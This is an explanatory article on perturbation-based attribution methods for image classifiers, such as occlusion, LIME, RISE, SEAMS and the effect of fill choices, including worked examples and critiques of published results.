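# Perturbation-based attribution for deep networks, its shortcomings and the alternatives they prompted

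## Explaining a prediction by changing the image

Perturbation-based attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. They hide, blur or replace parts of the input, run the model on the altered copies, and use the change in the output to measure how much those parts mattered. Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers, neural networks that take the pixels of a picture and return a probability for each of many classes, such as "goldfish" or "electric guitar". Even when a classifier is very accurate, the basis of any single prediction is unclear, because the calculation uses millions of learned numbers that mean nothing to a reader individually.

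Attribution assigns each part of an input a share of the responsibility for one output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field's mathematics, represents the result as a list of numbers, one for each input feature. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 input values (Abhishek and Kamath, *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, 2022), so people view the numbers as a picture laid over the photograph, called an attribution map or, in many papers, a heatmap or saliency map.

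A few more terms recur. The response is the model output under explanation, usually the score or probability of one class. A mask gives every pixel or region a value from 0 (removed) to 1 (kept). Since a standard classifier cannot accept an image with a hole in it, something has to go where the removed region was, and that something is the fill: grey, black, blur, noise or newly generated content. Many methods mask superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels of similar colour, rather than single pixels. If x is the image, r the fill and m the mask, the altered image is

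m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ r

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel.

### Why alter the input instead of reading the gradient

Using the gradient of the response produces a map with less computation. The gradient measures how fast the response would change under a very small change in each pixel, and one backward pass through the network computes it for all pixels at once. But this rate can mislead. Suppose the response rises with the amount of visible fur and levels off at 1 once half the fur is visible. When all the fur is visible, the curve is flat and the gradient is zero, even though hiding the whole animal would reduce the response from 1 to 0. Sarpong and Commey call this gradient saturation.

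Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, make the more basic objection that most attribution methods trace activity back from the output to the input without first defining what makes a region important. Their inventors justify the maps afterwards, by showing that the highlighted regions coincide with objects or that disturbing those regions changes the output substantially. A perturbation method has a clear meaning from the outset because it directly measures how the response changes when a region is removed.

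There is also evidence that some of the faster-to-compute maps have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that the results of some saliency methods, like those of an edge detector, depend on neither the model nor the process that generated its training data, though some gradient methods passed their tests. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) argues that methods which use only the model's scores pass such checks by construction, since scrambling the model scrambles the scores and therefore the map. This is right, but a map can depend on the model and still explain it poorly.

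Perturbation also treats the model as a black box, so the user needs its inputs and outputs but not its weights. The drawback is computation, because each altered copy of the image requires another run of the model. Abhishek and Kamath add a more important caveat. Because networks are non-linear, a result holds for the particular regions removed and the way they were removed, and may not carry over to other alterations.

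### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a classifier locates the object in a photograph or merely uses the surroundings. Their procedure is the simplest of all. Run the network on the untouched image and note the response. Cover one corner with a grey square and note the response again. Move the square by a fixed step, left to right and top to bottom, until it has visited the whole picture. The attribution for a position p is the drop:

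A(p) = f(x) − f(x with a grey square at p)

Zeiler and Fergus plotted the second term alone, so important places appear in their maps as dips; the subtraction turns the dips into peaks.

Their eight-layer network had learned 1,000 classes from 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, a public collection of labelled images. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still in view. In a picture of a car, the most active set of units in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. Three pictures establish little about networks in general, but they do show that the prediction need not depend on the strongest internal signal, which is a reason to measure the output directly.

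The user has to choose the size of the square, the step and the fill. Other researchers soon varied the fill, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) mentions a variant that uses random pixel values instead of grey.

### LIME

Hiding one region at a time can miss important evidence when two regions each carry enough evidence for the class, because covering either one alone does not change the prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe a similar problem in *Why Should I Trust You?*, from tests on product reviews. A procedure that deleted words one at a time did badly at finding the words a decision tree used, because a single deletion often left the prediction unchanged. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), hides random combinations of parts and uses regression to estimate each part's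 contribution.

1. Divide the image into superpixels with any standard segmentation algorithm.
2. Draw a random mask z′, a string of zeros and ones with one entry per superpixel. The number of superpixels to keep is itself random.
3. Build the image z in which every superpixel with a zero is grey, and record the response f(z).
4. Give the sample a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original image: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). The user sets the width σ.
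5. After many samples, find the linear model w · z′ that minimises Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w · z′)², with at most K non-zero coefficients.

Solving the last step exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues first pick K superpixels with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of those K superpixels by ordinary least squares. Each coefficient estimates how much the response rises when its superpixel is present instead of grey, for images close to the original.

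In one LIME example, Google's Inception network labelled a photograph "electric guitar" (probability 0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). With the explanation limited to ten image regions (K = 10), LIME highlighted the fretboard for "electric guitar", which explained the mistaken label. The explanation took about ten minutes to compute.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether such maps help people. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow, and the classifier learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, 10 trusted this classifier after seeing ten of its predictions, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Once they saw LIME's maps as well, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so a second look may account for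 part of the shift. The experiment also tested only a flaw that a few superpixels could show. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that no set of superpixels can explain a model that labels every sepia-toned image "retro", and that no linear fit will be faithful where the model's response is strongly non-linear even close to the original image.

### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, objected that superpixels may not match the regions that matter, and did without both the segmentation and the regression. RISE stands for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation. It defines the importance of a pixel λ as the average response over random masks M that keep the pixel:

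S(λ) = E[ f(x ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

Multiplying by the mask takes removed pixels to zero, so zero is the fill. Nobody can average over every mask, so RISE draws N of them and computes

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

The method runs the network on each masked image, weights each mask by the network's response, adds up the weighted masks, and corrects for how often the masks keep each pixel.

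Petsiuk and colleagues draw their masks on a coarse grid because switching pixels on and off independently would produce speckle, to which networks can react erratically, and leave far too many possible masks to sample. They fill a 7 by 7 grid with zeros and ones, each with probability one half. They then enlarge it to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values, and cut out a 224 by 224 window at a random offset. The resulting masks are soft, with values anywhere between 0 and 1, and their cells fall in different places each time. They used 4,000 masks for the network VGG16 and 8,000 for the deeper ResNet-50.

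ResNet-50 identified a cow in a photograph of several sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that black sheep were scarce in the training data, which is plausible but cannot be confirmed from the map. They also report that some maps are noisy, especially when objects differ in size. The scores need careful reading too, because a pixel with no influence receives the average response over all masks rather than zero. RISE remains in use, and *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detectors, recommends it because it needs no access to the model's internals.

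Other methods search for a single best mask instead of combining the results of many. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) introduced such a search. Fong and colleagues later fixed the mask's area in advance and called the smallest mask that reaches a chosen response an extremal perturbation.

### Three choices in every removal method

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 published methods share one construction and differ only in three independent choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise each feature's influence. The measured behaviour is often the response for one class, but it can also be the prediction's error against the true label or the average error over a dataset. A summary is necessary because d regions allow 2ᵈ combinations of present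 and absent, too many for anyone to read.

The table lists the choices for the methods above, following the classification in the companion paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020).

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | zeros | response for one class | drop when one region goes |
| LIME (images) | a default value such as grey | response for one class | coefficients of a linear fit |
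| RISE | zeros | response for one class | mean response when the region stays |
| Meaningful perturbations | blur | response for one class | small region whose removal lowers the response |
| Extremal perturbations | blur | response for one class | region of fixed size that keeps the response high |

The table lists zeros for occlusion, while Zeiler and Fergus describe a grey square. Both can be correct, because they subtracted the average training image from each image before feeding it to the network. For ImageNet, that average is close to uniform grey, so a zero at the network's input corresponds to grey in the picture.

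Occlusion, LIME and RISE thus differ mainly in how they summarize the classifier's responses, and this alone can change the scores considerably. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and a lawn, and a classifier's response for "dog" is 1 if at least one dog is visible and 0 otherwise. Occluding one region at a time gives all three regions a score of 0, since at least one dog always remains visible. RISE, keeping each region with probability one half, gives each dog 1 and the lawn 0.75. A linear fit over all eight masks with equal weights gives each dog 0.5 and the lawn 0. If LIME's σ is small enough, only images with a single missing superpixel still count, and the fit gives three zeros, as occlusion does. All of these scores are correct, but they measure different properties of the same classifier.

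The most common summary among the 26 methods is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Using it also requires first deciding what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and they cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

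### Deletion and insertion scores

If methods disagree this much, researchers need a way to grade their maps. Comparing a map with a person's outline of the object measures agreement with that person. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road. A map that correctly marks the road would lose points under this comparison, so they proposed two automatic scores instead.

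The deletion score starts from the full image and removes pixels in batches, beginning with those the map ranks as most important. The response is recorded after each batch, and the score is the area under the curve of response against the fraction of pixels removed. A good map makes the response collapse early, so a lower score is better. The insertion score starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. Here the response should climb early, so a higher score is better. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) had already used a similar idea, grading heatmaps by how fast performance decayed when the most salient regions were removed first.

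The insertion and deletion scores use different fills for practical reasons. Restoring pixels onto a plain canvas can create false evidence. For example, a classifier may mistake an oval patch on grey for a balloon. Blur reduces this problem, so insertion starts from a blurred image. For deletion, blurring a small area removes too little, because a good classifier can often recover the missing detail from the surrounding pixels, so Petsiuk and colleagues set the deleted pixels to a constant value.

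The ImageNet results below are rounded to three decimal places. Grad-CAM is the only method compared that needs access to the network's internals. It builds its map from gradients and activations in a late layer.

| Method | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
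| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE leads in every column, but it used more model runs than occlusion or LIME. Occlusion used a 64-pixel square and a step of 8, which takes 441 runs per image if the square stays inside the frame. LIME used 1,000 samples, and RISE used 4,000 or 8,000. The deletion score also removes pixels in much the same way that RISE does when it builds its maps, which may explain part of RISE's advantage.

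### Three complaints

Fong and colleagues value perturbation because its meaning is clear, but they see problems with keeping it clear in practice. The first is that representative perturbations are hard to choose. There are too many to examine, since RISE's 7 by 7 grid alone allows 2⁴⁹ patterns, about 560 trillion, before any shifting. Large perturbations also have large effects on average, whatever part of the image they cover. The informative ones are therefore small perturbations with a large effect, and finding them requires a search.

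An unrestricted search, however, usually produces pathological perturbations. These trigger adversarial effects, in which a contrived pattern of small changes makes the output wrong even though the object is still clearly visible. Such perturbations reveal little about how the network behaves on ordinary images.

The usual remedy is to regularise the search by penalising large or irregular masks. The selected mask then maximises a weighted sum of response, area and smoothness, which have no common unit. Different weights produce different masks, and Fong and colleagues see no clear way to compare them.

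## Regions that are necessary and regions that are sufficient

Even a perfect mask search requires a definition of "the region that drives the output." The phrase can mean the part of the image the network cannot do without, the part that is enough by itself, or the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. These can be different places in one image, but all three are displayed as the same kind of heatmap.

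### Four definitions

Let f(S) be the response when region S stays visible and the fill covers everything else. The response counts as high when it reaches a chosen level t.

A region S is sufficient if f(S) ≥ t. The preservation game is a search for the smallest sufficient region. A region S is necessary if the response falls below t when the fill covers only S. The deletion game is a search for the smallest necessary region. S is therefore necessary exactly when the rest of the image is not sufficient. This sense of "necessary" is weaker than the everyday one, because S can be necessary even if the response stays at or above t when any single part of S is covered on its own.

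Fong and colleagues also describe a hybrid of the two games, taken from earlier work by Dabkowski and Gal. It maximises f(S) − f(the rest), so the response should stay high when only the chosen region is shown and fall when that region is removed.

A gradient measures sensitivity to a tiny change in each pixel, not the effect of removing it. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* uses a linear classifier, f(x) = w · x + b, to show how far this can be from attribution. The gradient is w for every image, so the map is the same whether the photograph shows a robin or an empty room. Differentiating the same classifier with respect to the mask instead of the pixels gives w ⊙ x, which is large only where the weight and the pixel value are both large.

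The terms are easy to mix up. The same paper used the deletion game on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and found that the essential parts of three pictures were the face of a Pekinese, the upper half of a truck and a spoon on a plate of chocolate sauce. It calls these parts minimally sufficient, but the deletion game shows only that they are necessary, because GoogLeNet loses the label without them. Testing whether they are sufficient would mean showing GoogLeNet each part alone, such as the upper half of the truck, and checking whether it still recognises the object.

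### Three regions, two rules

Suppose a photograph has three regions: a bird's head (A), its wing (B) and the sky (C). The response is 0.9 if A or B is visible and 0.1 otherwise.

As with the two dogs and the lawn, removing one region at a time gives all three regions a score of 0. The gradient saturates too. If a and b stand for how visible the two regions are, from 0 to 1, a smooth version of the rule is

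f = 0.1 + 0.8 · (1 − (1 − a)(1 − b))

and its slope in a is 0.8 · (1 − b), which is zero when B is fully visible.

The response drops only when both A and B are hidden, so the deletion game returns the pair. Either region alone preserves the response, so A and B tie in the preservation game. The hybrid scores A alone at 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 and the pair at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it returns the pair.

RISE keeps each region half the time and gives A and B a score of 0.9 each. C has no influence, so it gets the average response over all masks, 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.7. In a linear fit with equal weights, the coefficient of a region is the average response with the region minus the average without it. For A and B that is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and for C it is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.

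Now change the rule so that the response is 0.9 only if A and B are both visible.

| Method | A or B is enough | A and B are both needed |
|---|---|---|
| One region removed at a time (A, B, C) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.8, 0 |
| Deletion game | A and B together | A or B, a tie |
| Preservation game | A or B, a tie | A and B together |
| Hybrid | A and B together | A and B together |
| RISE (A, B, C) | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 |
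| Linear fit, equal weights (A, B, C) | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |

The two games have opposite answers, but the linear fit is the same for both, and Shapley values would be too. Every RISE score drops by 0.4, so a heatmap with colours scaled from its lowest to its highest value would look identical in both cases. A reader of either map could not tell whether hiding the bird's head would remove the label, though it would under one rule and would make no difference under the other.

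Trained networks combine evidence at least partly in the second way. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a photograph of a seashore that a VGG network labelled "shopping cart" because a fence on the coast looked like one. The network's confidence was 52% with the fence alone and above 83% with the fence and its reflection, although the reflection was not enough on its own.

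The two games are linked if revealing more of an image never lowers the response. In that case, a region is necessary exactly when it overlaps every sufficient region, since any sufficient region it missed would stay visible and keep the response up. A complete list of minimal sufficient regions therefore determines all the necessary ones, but a single sufficient region does not. In real networks, however, revealing more of an image can lower the response. In one test from *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, obscuring a truck's back bumper raised the "truck" probability from 0.717 to 0.850.

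### How many sufficient regions an image has

A "minimal" region may be the smallest that reaches the level, or merely one that cannot lose any part without falling below it. Suppose a bird's head, which fills one patch, and its wing, which fills two, each reach the level, but half the wing does not. Both regions are minimal in the second sense, but only the head is in the first. Even the first sense allows ties, because no mask smaller than an extremal perturbation, as Fong and colleagues define it, reaches the level, but a different mask of the same size might.

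In *What made you do this?* (2018), Carter, Mueller and colleagues set out to list several sufficient regions per input instead of one. The features can be pixels, words or DNA bases, and they replace a removed feature with its average value. For a decision that requires f ≥ τ, the procedure has three steps.

1. Starting from the full input, mask the feature whose loss lowers the response least, and repeat until nothing is left.
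2. Starting from an empty input, restore the features in reverse order until the response reaches τ. The restored features form one sufficient subset.
3. Mask that subset permanently and repeat both steps on what remains, until the remainder can no longer reach τ.

The first step has to run to the end. On one handwritten 9, the response fell below the threshold of 0.7, then rose above it again as more pixels were removed, so stopping at the first fall would have produced a larger subset than necessary.

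Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single feature from a subset makes it insufficient, and that masking all the subsets together brings the response below τ. The union of the subsets is therefore a necessary region, though not always the smallest. They also prove that the procedure handles both rules in the table correctly, returning two subsets when either of two groups of features is enough and one combined subset when both are needed.

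The subsets cannot share features, which keeps the list short but can leave out other sufficient subsets. If any two of three regions are enough, there are three sufficient pairs. The procedure finds one pair and then stops, because the remaining region is not enough on its own.

The number of sufficient subsets found depends on the task. Carter and colleagues trained a text network to predict ratings of a beer's aroma from written reviews. Most reviews with a strong prediction had one or two sufficient subsets, and one review of a barley wine had three. In networks trained to predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA, across 422 datasets, there was generally only one.

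Computation limits the method on photographs. The first sweep over a 28 by 28 digit takes 784 + 783 + … + 1 = 307,720 model evaluations, and a 224 by 224 photograph would need about 1.26 billion if each pixel were one feature. Shitole and colleagues therefore divided images into 7 by 7 patches. They called a set of patches a minimal sufficient explanation if it kept at least 90% of the original confidence and dropping any patch would take it below that level. Their beam search grows several sets in parallel, one patch at a time, using an attention map to help choose candidates and keeping the sets with the highest confidence.

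They ran it on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet with a VGG network, filling masked areas with zeros. About 80% of the images had a sufficient region of ten patches (a fifth of the picture) or fewer. When they chose the patches with Grad-CAM or I-GOS, a mask-optimisation method guided by gradients, the figure was about 50%.

The counts of distinct regions are harder to interpret. For the widest search, Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 regions per image if the regions may not overlap, and 4.51 if two regions may share one patch. They also report how many images had each number of regions:

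| Distinct regions found | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared patch | 79% | 15% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| At most one shared patch | 59% | 16% | 8% | 5% | 2% |

These figures are inconsistent. The paper gives the most common number of regions as two in the first case and three in the second, but its percentages imply that most images have only one. The few images missing from the table could not raise the averages to about two and about five without a much larger variance than the paper reports. The percentages support only the claim that at least 18% of images have two or more separate sufficient regions, and at least 31% do if the regions may share one patch. Both percentages may be underestimates, since a narrower search found fewer. When an image has more than one sufficient region, a map of just one leaves out another that meets the same standard.

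Shitole and colleagues also tested whether seeing the alternatives helps people. They drew up to three sufficient regions as a graph, with branches showing how the network's confidence falls as patches are removed. Sixty engineering students, in three groups, looked at pairs of partly hidden images and predicted which one the network would score higher. The group with graphs got 8.6 out of 10 right, compared with 5.4 for the group with I-GOS heatmaps and 5.3 for the group with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Guessing would get 5. A later paper, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), reports 57% accuracy without any explanation, so the heatmaps did not help and may have hurt slightly.

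The comparison favours the graph because the questions were about the network's confidence on partial images, which the graph displays. In a follow-up with 40 more students, scores fell significantly when the researchers showed only the sufficient regions, without the branches below them. Students needed to see what happened when parts were removed, as well as the alternative regions.

A sufficient region may also make no sense to a person. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) found that classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, remained confident with 95% of the image masked and nothing recognisable left. On ImageNet, border pixels alone were enough to train and test a network. The paper argues that these pixels contain valid statistical patterns in the benchmark. If so, such a region is an accurate finding about the network,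 even if it looks odd.

### Sufficient pixels and sensitive pixels

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEAMS, the newest of these methods, whose objective explicitly looks for a sufficient region. SEAMS learns a soft mask for one image at a time and fills the area outside it with a mixture of a strong blur and a heavily distorted copy of the same image. It adjusts the mask to minimise the squared difference between the network's output on this composite and its output on the original, plus a penalty on the mask's area. The output can be a class probability or an internal representation. The penalty weight is fixed at 2, so SEAMS still has the kind of trade-off between response and area that Fong and colleagues criticised.

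Most of the tests use vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) had already applied the 90% definition to such networks. The results for one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, show how far sufficiency and necessity can diverge. The first column below gives the average class probability when only the top 10% of pixels remain. The second is a form of the deletion score. Both tests replace the removed pixels by interpolating from neighbouring ones and adding noise. DAVE and LeGrad are gradient-based methods for transformers, and iGOS++ is a successor to I-GOS.

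| Method | Top 10% kept (higher is better) | Top pixels removed first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2% | 39.7 |
| DAVE | 56.4% | 64.7 |
| iGOS++ | 42.8% | 27.4 |
| LeGrad | 26.0% | 23.2 |

SEAMS is the best of the four at preserving the response and LeGrad the worst, but LeGrad is the best at destroying it, so a method's rank on one measure can't stand in for its rank on the other. The absolute values in the first column should be treated with caution, because interpolation can rebuild much of a picture from an even sample of pixels. On a smaller transformer, ViT-S/16, a random scatter of 10% of the pixels kept 51.6% of the class probability, compared with 58.8% for SEAMS.

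For the contrast with sensitivity, Trędowicz and colleagues used an adversarial attack on 100 correctly classified images. The attack repeatedly adjusts pixels in the direction that most damages the correct prediction, but it can change only the top 5% of pixels in a given map, each by at most 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. It should succeed easily if the output is very sensitive to those pixels.

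| Map that selects the pixels | Attack success, ViT-B/16 | Attack success, DeiT-III-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 85.2% | 56.5% |
| LeGrad | 90.1% | 65.9% |
| DAVE | 92.6% | 62.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 92.6% | 56.5% |
| Input × gradient | 97.5% | 61.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 98.8% | 71.8% |

The results go in the predicted direction, but the evidence is weak. SEAMS ties with SmoothGrad on the second network, and DAVE needs the same minimum attack strength as SEAMS on both. The printed rates fit totals of 81 and 85 images rather than 100. If those were the totals, the gap between SEAMS and LeGrad on ViT-B/16 is four images. An 85% success rate also means that the sufficient pixels were highly sensitive. The two properties are defined differently, but they overlap a good deal in these networks.

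Trędowicz and colleagues give a second illustration with pictures of several similar objects, such as a basket of strawberries or a row of monitors. DAVE highlights all of them, while SEAMS highlights only one or a few, since one strawberry is enough to preserve the prediction. They say DAVE highlights every strawberry because each one individually influences the output. That can only be true if extra strawberries still raise the response a little. If one were completely sufficient, removing any single strawberry would change nothing, as with A and B under the first rule, and a pure measure of sensitivity would highlight none.

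SEAMS also offers indirect evidence that sufficient regions are not unique. Masks for ViT-S/16 and for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, had a correlation of only about 0.3, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 between runs on the same network with different random seeds. Yet when ViT-S/16 was given only the pixels chosen for ConvNeXt-Tiny, it kept 60.3% of the class probability, slightly more than with the pixels chosen for ViT-S/16 itself. Both figures are close to the 51.6% for random scatter, so this evidence is suggestive at most. Carter and colleagues found the opposite with digits and beer reviews, where a subset sufficient for one network was usually not sufficient for another of similar accuracy.

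### Different questions, different maps

All these methods seem defensible, because they answer different questions and should therefore give different maps. With the classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies, someone who suspects a shortcut wants to know whether snow alone produces the label "wolf" (sufficiency). Someone who plans to use the classifier in summer wants to know whether the label survives without snow (necessity). A map that correctly shows which regions are sufficient can mislead someone who needs to know which are necessary.

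There are general reasons to prefer either question. Carter and colleagues favour sufficiency because a sufficient region supports the prediction by itself, while the effect of deleting a region depends on everything left in the picture. But a test of sufficiency shows the network an image that is almost entirely fill. Trędowicz and colleagues write that their masks are sufficient only in combination with the fill, and that nobody should read them as importance maps in the usual sense. For one photograph of a spaniel, the class probability was 0.93 with the chosen pixels on a blurred background and 0.34 with the same pixels on grey.

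The defence therefore works only if whoever publishes a map states the question it is meant to answer, along with the response, the threshold and the fill. The label "Important regions in red" omits all of these. It would also help a great deal to report the response with the highlighted region alone and the response with that region removed, which requires only two runs of the model. For the bird's head, these two numbers are 0.9 and 0.9 under the first rule and 0.1 and 0.1 under the second, so they distinguish two cases that look identical in a linear fit.

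Anyone who shows one sufficient region should also say whether they looked for others and how thoroughly. Shitole and colleagues' widest search took about 28 seconds per image on one GPU, compared with 3 seconds for Grad-CAM. That is slow for a large dataset but practical for the few images in a typical paper.

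## What replaces a removed region

In the SEAMS tests, the class probability for a photograph of a spaniel fell by more than half when the same pixels were shown on grey instead of a blurred background. Only the fill had changed, so it caused the whole drop. Methods that remove parts of an image cannot easily avoid this effect, because a convolutional network needs a value at every pixel. It slides small filters across the image and multiplies each value under the filter by a learned weight. Whatever replaces a deleted region is new input, so the change in the network's response combines the effects of removing the region and adding the fill.

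### Common fills

| Fill | What goes into the region | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | One colour, such as black, grey or the average of the dataset | Regions that already have this colour seem unimportant |
| Noise | A random value for each pixel | Adds a texture that photographs rarely contain |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the region | Colours and rough shapes survive |
| Shuffled pixels | The region's own pixels in random order | Colours survive, and only the arrangement goes |
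| Borrowed patch | A patch of the same size from another image | Brings in foreign objects and textures |
| Generated content | Whatever a second model paints in to suit the surroundings | May put back what was there |

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) found no clear justification for any of the usual replacements. Black is popular because zero times any weight is zero, which makes it seem neutral, but networks also add learned constants at each layer, and the argument fails anyway when only part of the image is black. After blurring entire ImageNet photographs, Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell by eye what the pictures showed, so a network may be able to as well.

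### Two meanings of absence

A single fill is one guess at what the region might have contained. A more careful method inserts many possible contents and averages the responses, but it then needs a rule for choosing them. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, compared two such rules. Let S be the removed region, R the rest of the image, and x_S and x_R their pixel values. The sums run over all possible contents of S:

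marginal: f(R) = Σ p(x_S) · f(x_S, x_R)

conditional: f(R) = Σ p(x_S | x_R) · f(x_S, x_R)

Marginal removal samples replacement contents according to their frequency in the dataset, regardless of the rest of the input, while conditional removal samples them according to how often they occur with the rest of that particular input.

The difference matters most when two regions are correlated and the network uses only one. Suppose half of all photographs show rails, and a train appears in 90% of those and 10% of the rest, so half of all photographs show a train. The network's response for "train" is 0.9 if a train is visible and 0.1 otherwise, whether or not there are rails. The photograph to explain shows both a train and rails. An "empty" fill is a constant that the network treats as the absence of a train.

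| Visible regions | Empty fill | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train and rails | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Train only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rails only | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear-fit score, train | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Linear-fit score, rails | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

Removing the train lowers the response by 0.4 under the marginal rule but by only 0.08 under the conditional rule, which usually puts a train back because the rails make one likely. Under the conditional rule, the linear fit also gives the rails a positive score, though the network's response doesn't depend on them. The rails alone would even count as sufficient in the preservation game with a threshold of 0.8.

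Marginal removal assigns credit correctly here, but it produces unusual pictures. When the rails are visible, half of its composites have no train, compared with 10% of real photographs. If rails never occurred without a train, those composites would match nothing in the training data. We assumed that the imaginary network handles them correctly, but a real one might not.

The marginal answer is better for finding out what the network uses, because the score for the rails reflects a fact about photographs rather than about the network. The conditional answer is suited to measuring how much the region adds to what the rest of the picture already reveals about the network's response.

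### One flood detector, five fills

Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested how much the choice of fill alone can change an attribution map. They used a U-Net, a convolutional network, to label every pixel as water or background. The data were about 450 hand-labelled, 512-by-512-pixel radar images of eleven floods from the Sentinel-1 satellites, split 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets. Radar images are a demanding test because their pixel values have a physical meaning. Water returns little of the signal and looks dark, so a dark fill resembles water.

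Schlegel and Hänsch scored each patch by replacing it and averaging the drop in water probability over all the pixels outside the patch that the network had originally labelled as water. A positive score means that the patch supported the prediction of water elsewhere, and a negative score means that it was counter-evidence. A negative score for a patch of water therefore means that the average water probability of the remaining water pixels rose when the patch was replaced, not that the network misclassified the patch as land.

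They compared five fills on patches of 32 by 32 pixels:

- Channel minimum: the lowest value in each radar channel of the image.
- Class mean: the average value of the background pixels in the same image.
- Stochastic constant: one value for the whole patch, drawn at random from a normal distribution fitted to its surroundings.
- Patch substitution: a random patch from another image.
- Pixel shuffling: the patch's own pixels in random order.

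The last three involve chance, so they repeated them and averaged the maps. They also sorted the images into five clusters, with the following results for the class mean:

| Cluster | Water coverage | Score of water | Score of background |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Extremely high | Negative | Near zero or positive |
| II | High | Positive | Negative |
| III | Moderate | Negative | Near zero or negative |
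| IV | Low | Negative | Near zero or negative |
| V | Extremely low | Positive | Near zero or negative |

Water is thus counter-evidence in Cluster I but support in Cluster II, although both contain large areas of it. Schlegel and Hänsch suggest that the fill covers bright, rough spots in the water of Cluster I, making the rest easier to recognise, but covers clean dark water in Cluster II, making recognition harder. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

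The change of sign between clusters also results partly from how Schlegel and Hänsch identified the clusters. They used a plot that places images close together when seven of their properties are similar. Four of these properties were the average and spread of the class-mean scores on water and on background, so images with opposite signs were likely to end up in different clusters.

The comparison between fills does not depend on the grouping in the same way, and it is more worrying. In Cluster II, filling with the class mean gives water positive scores and background negative ones, while pixel shuffling reverses both signs. The images and the network are the same, so the change in the explanation comes from the choice of fill.

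When the channel minimum replaces a removed region, nearly all scores are positive in every cluster, and background generally scores higher than water. This is probably because a very dark patch on land looks like a strange piece of water and disturbs the prediction, while the same patch on water changes much less. A reader unaware of this would conclude that the network detects floods mainly from dry land.

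Stochastic constants and borrowed patches gave maps similar to those from the class mean. Most pixels in the dataset are background, so most random draws are too. Pixel shuffling highlighted the boundaries between water and land, and rivers narrower than the patch. Shuffling keeps the brightness values but destroys their arrangement, which matters most where two kinds of surface meet.

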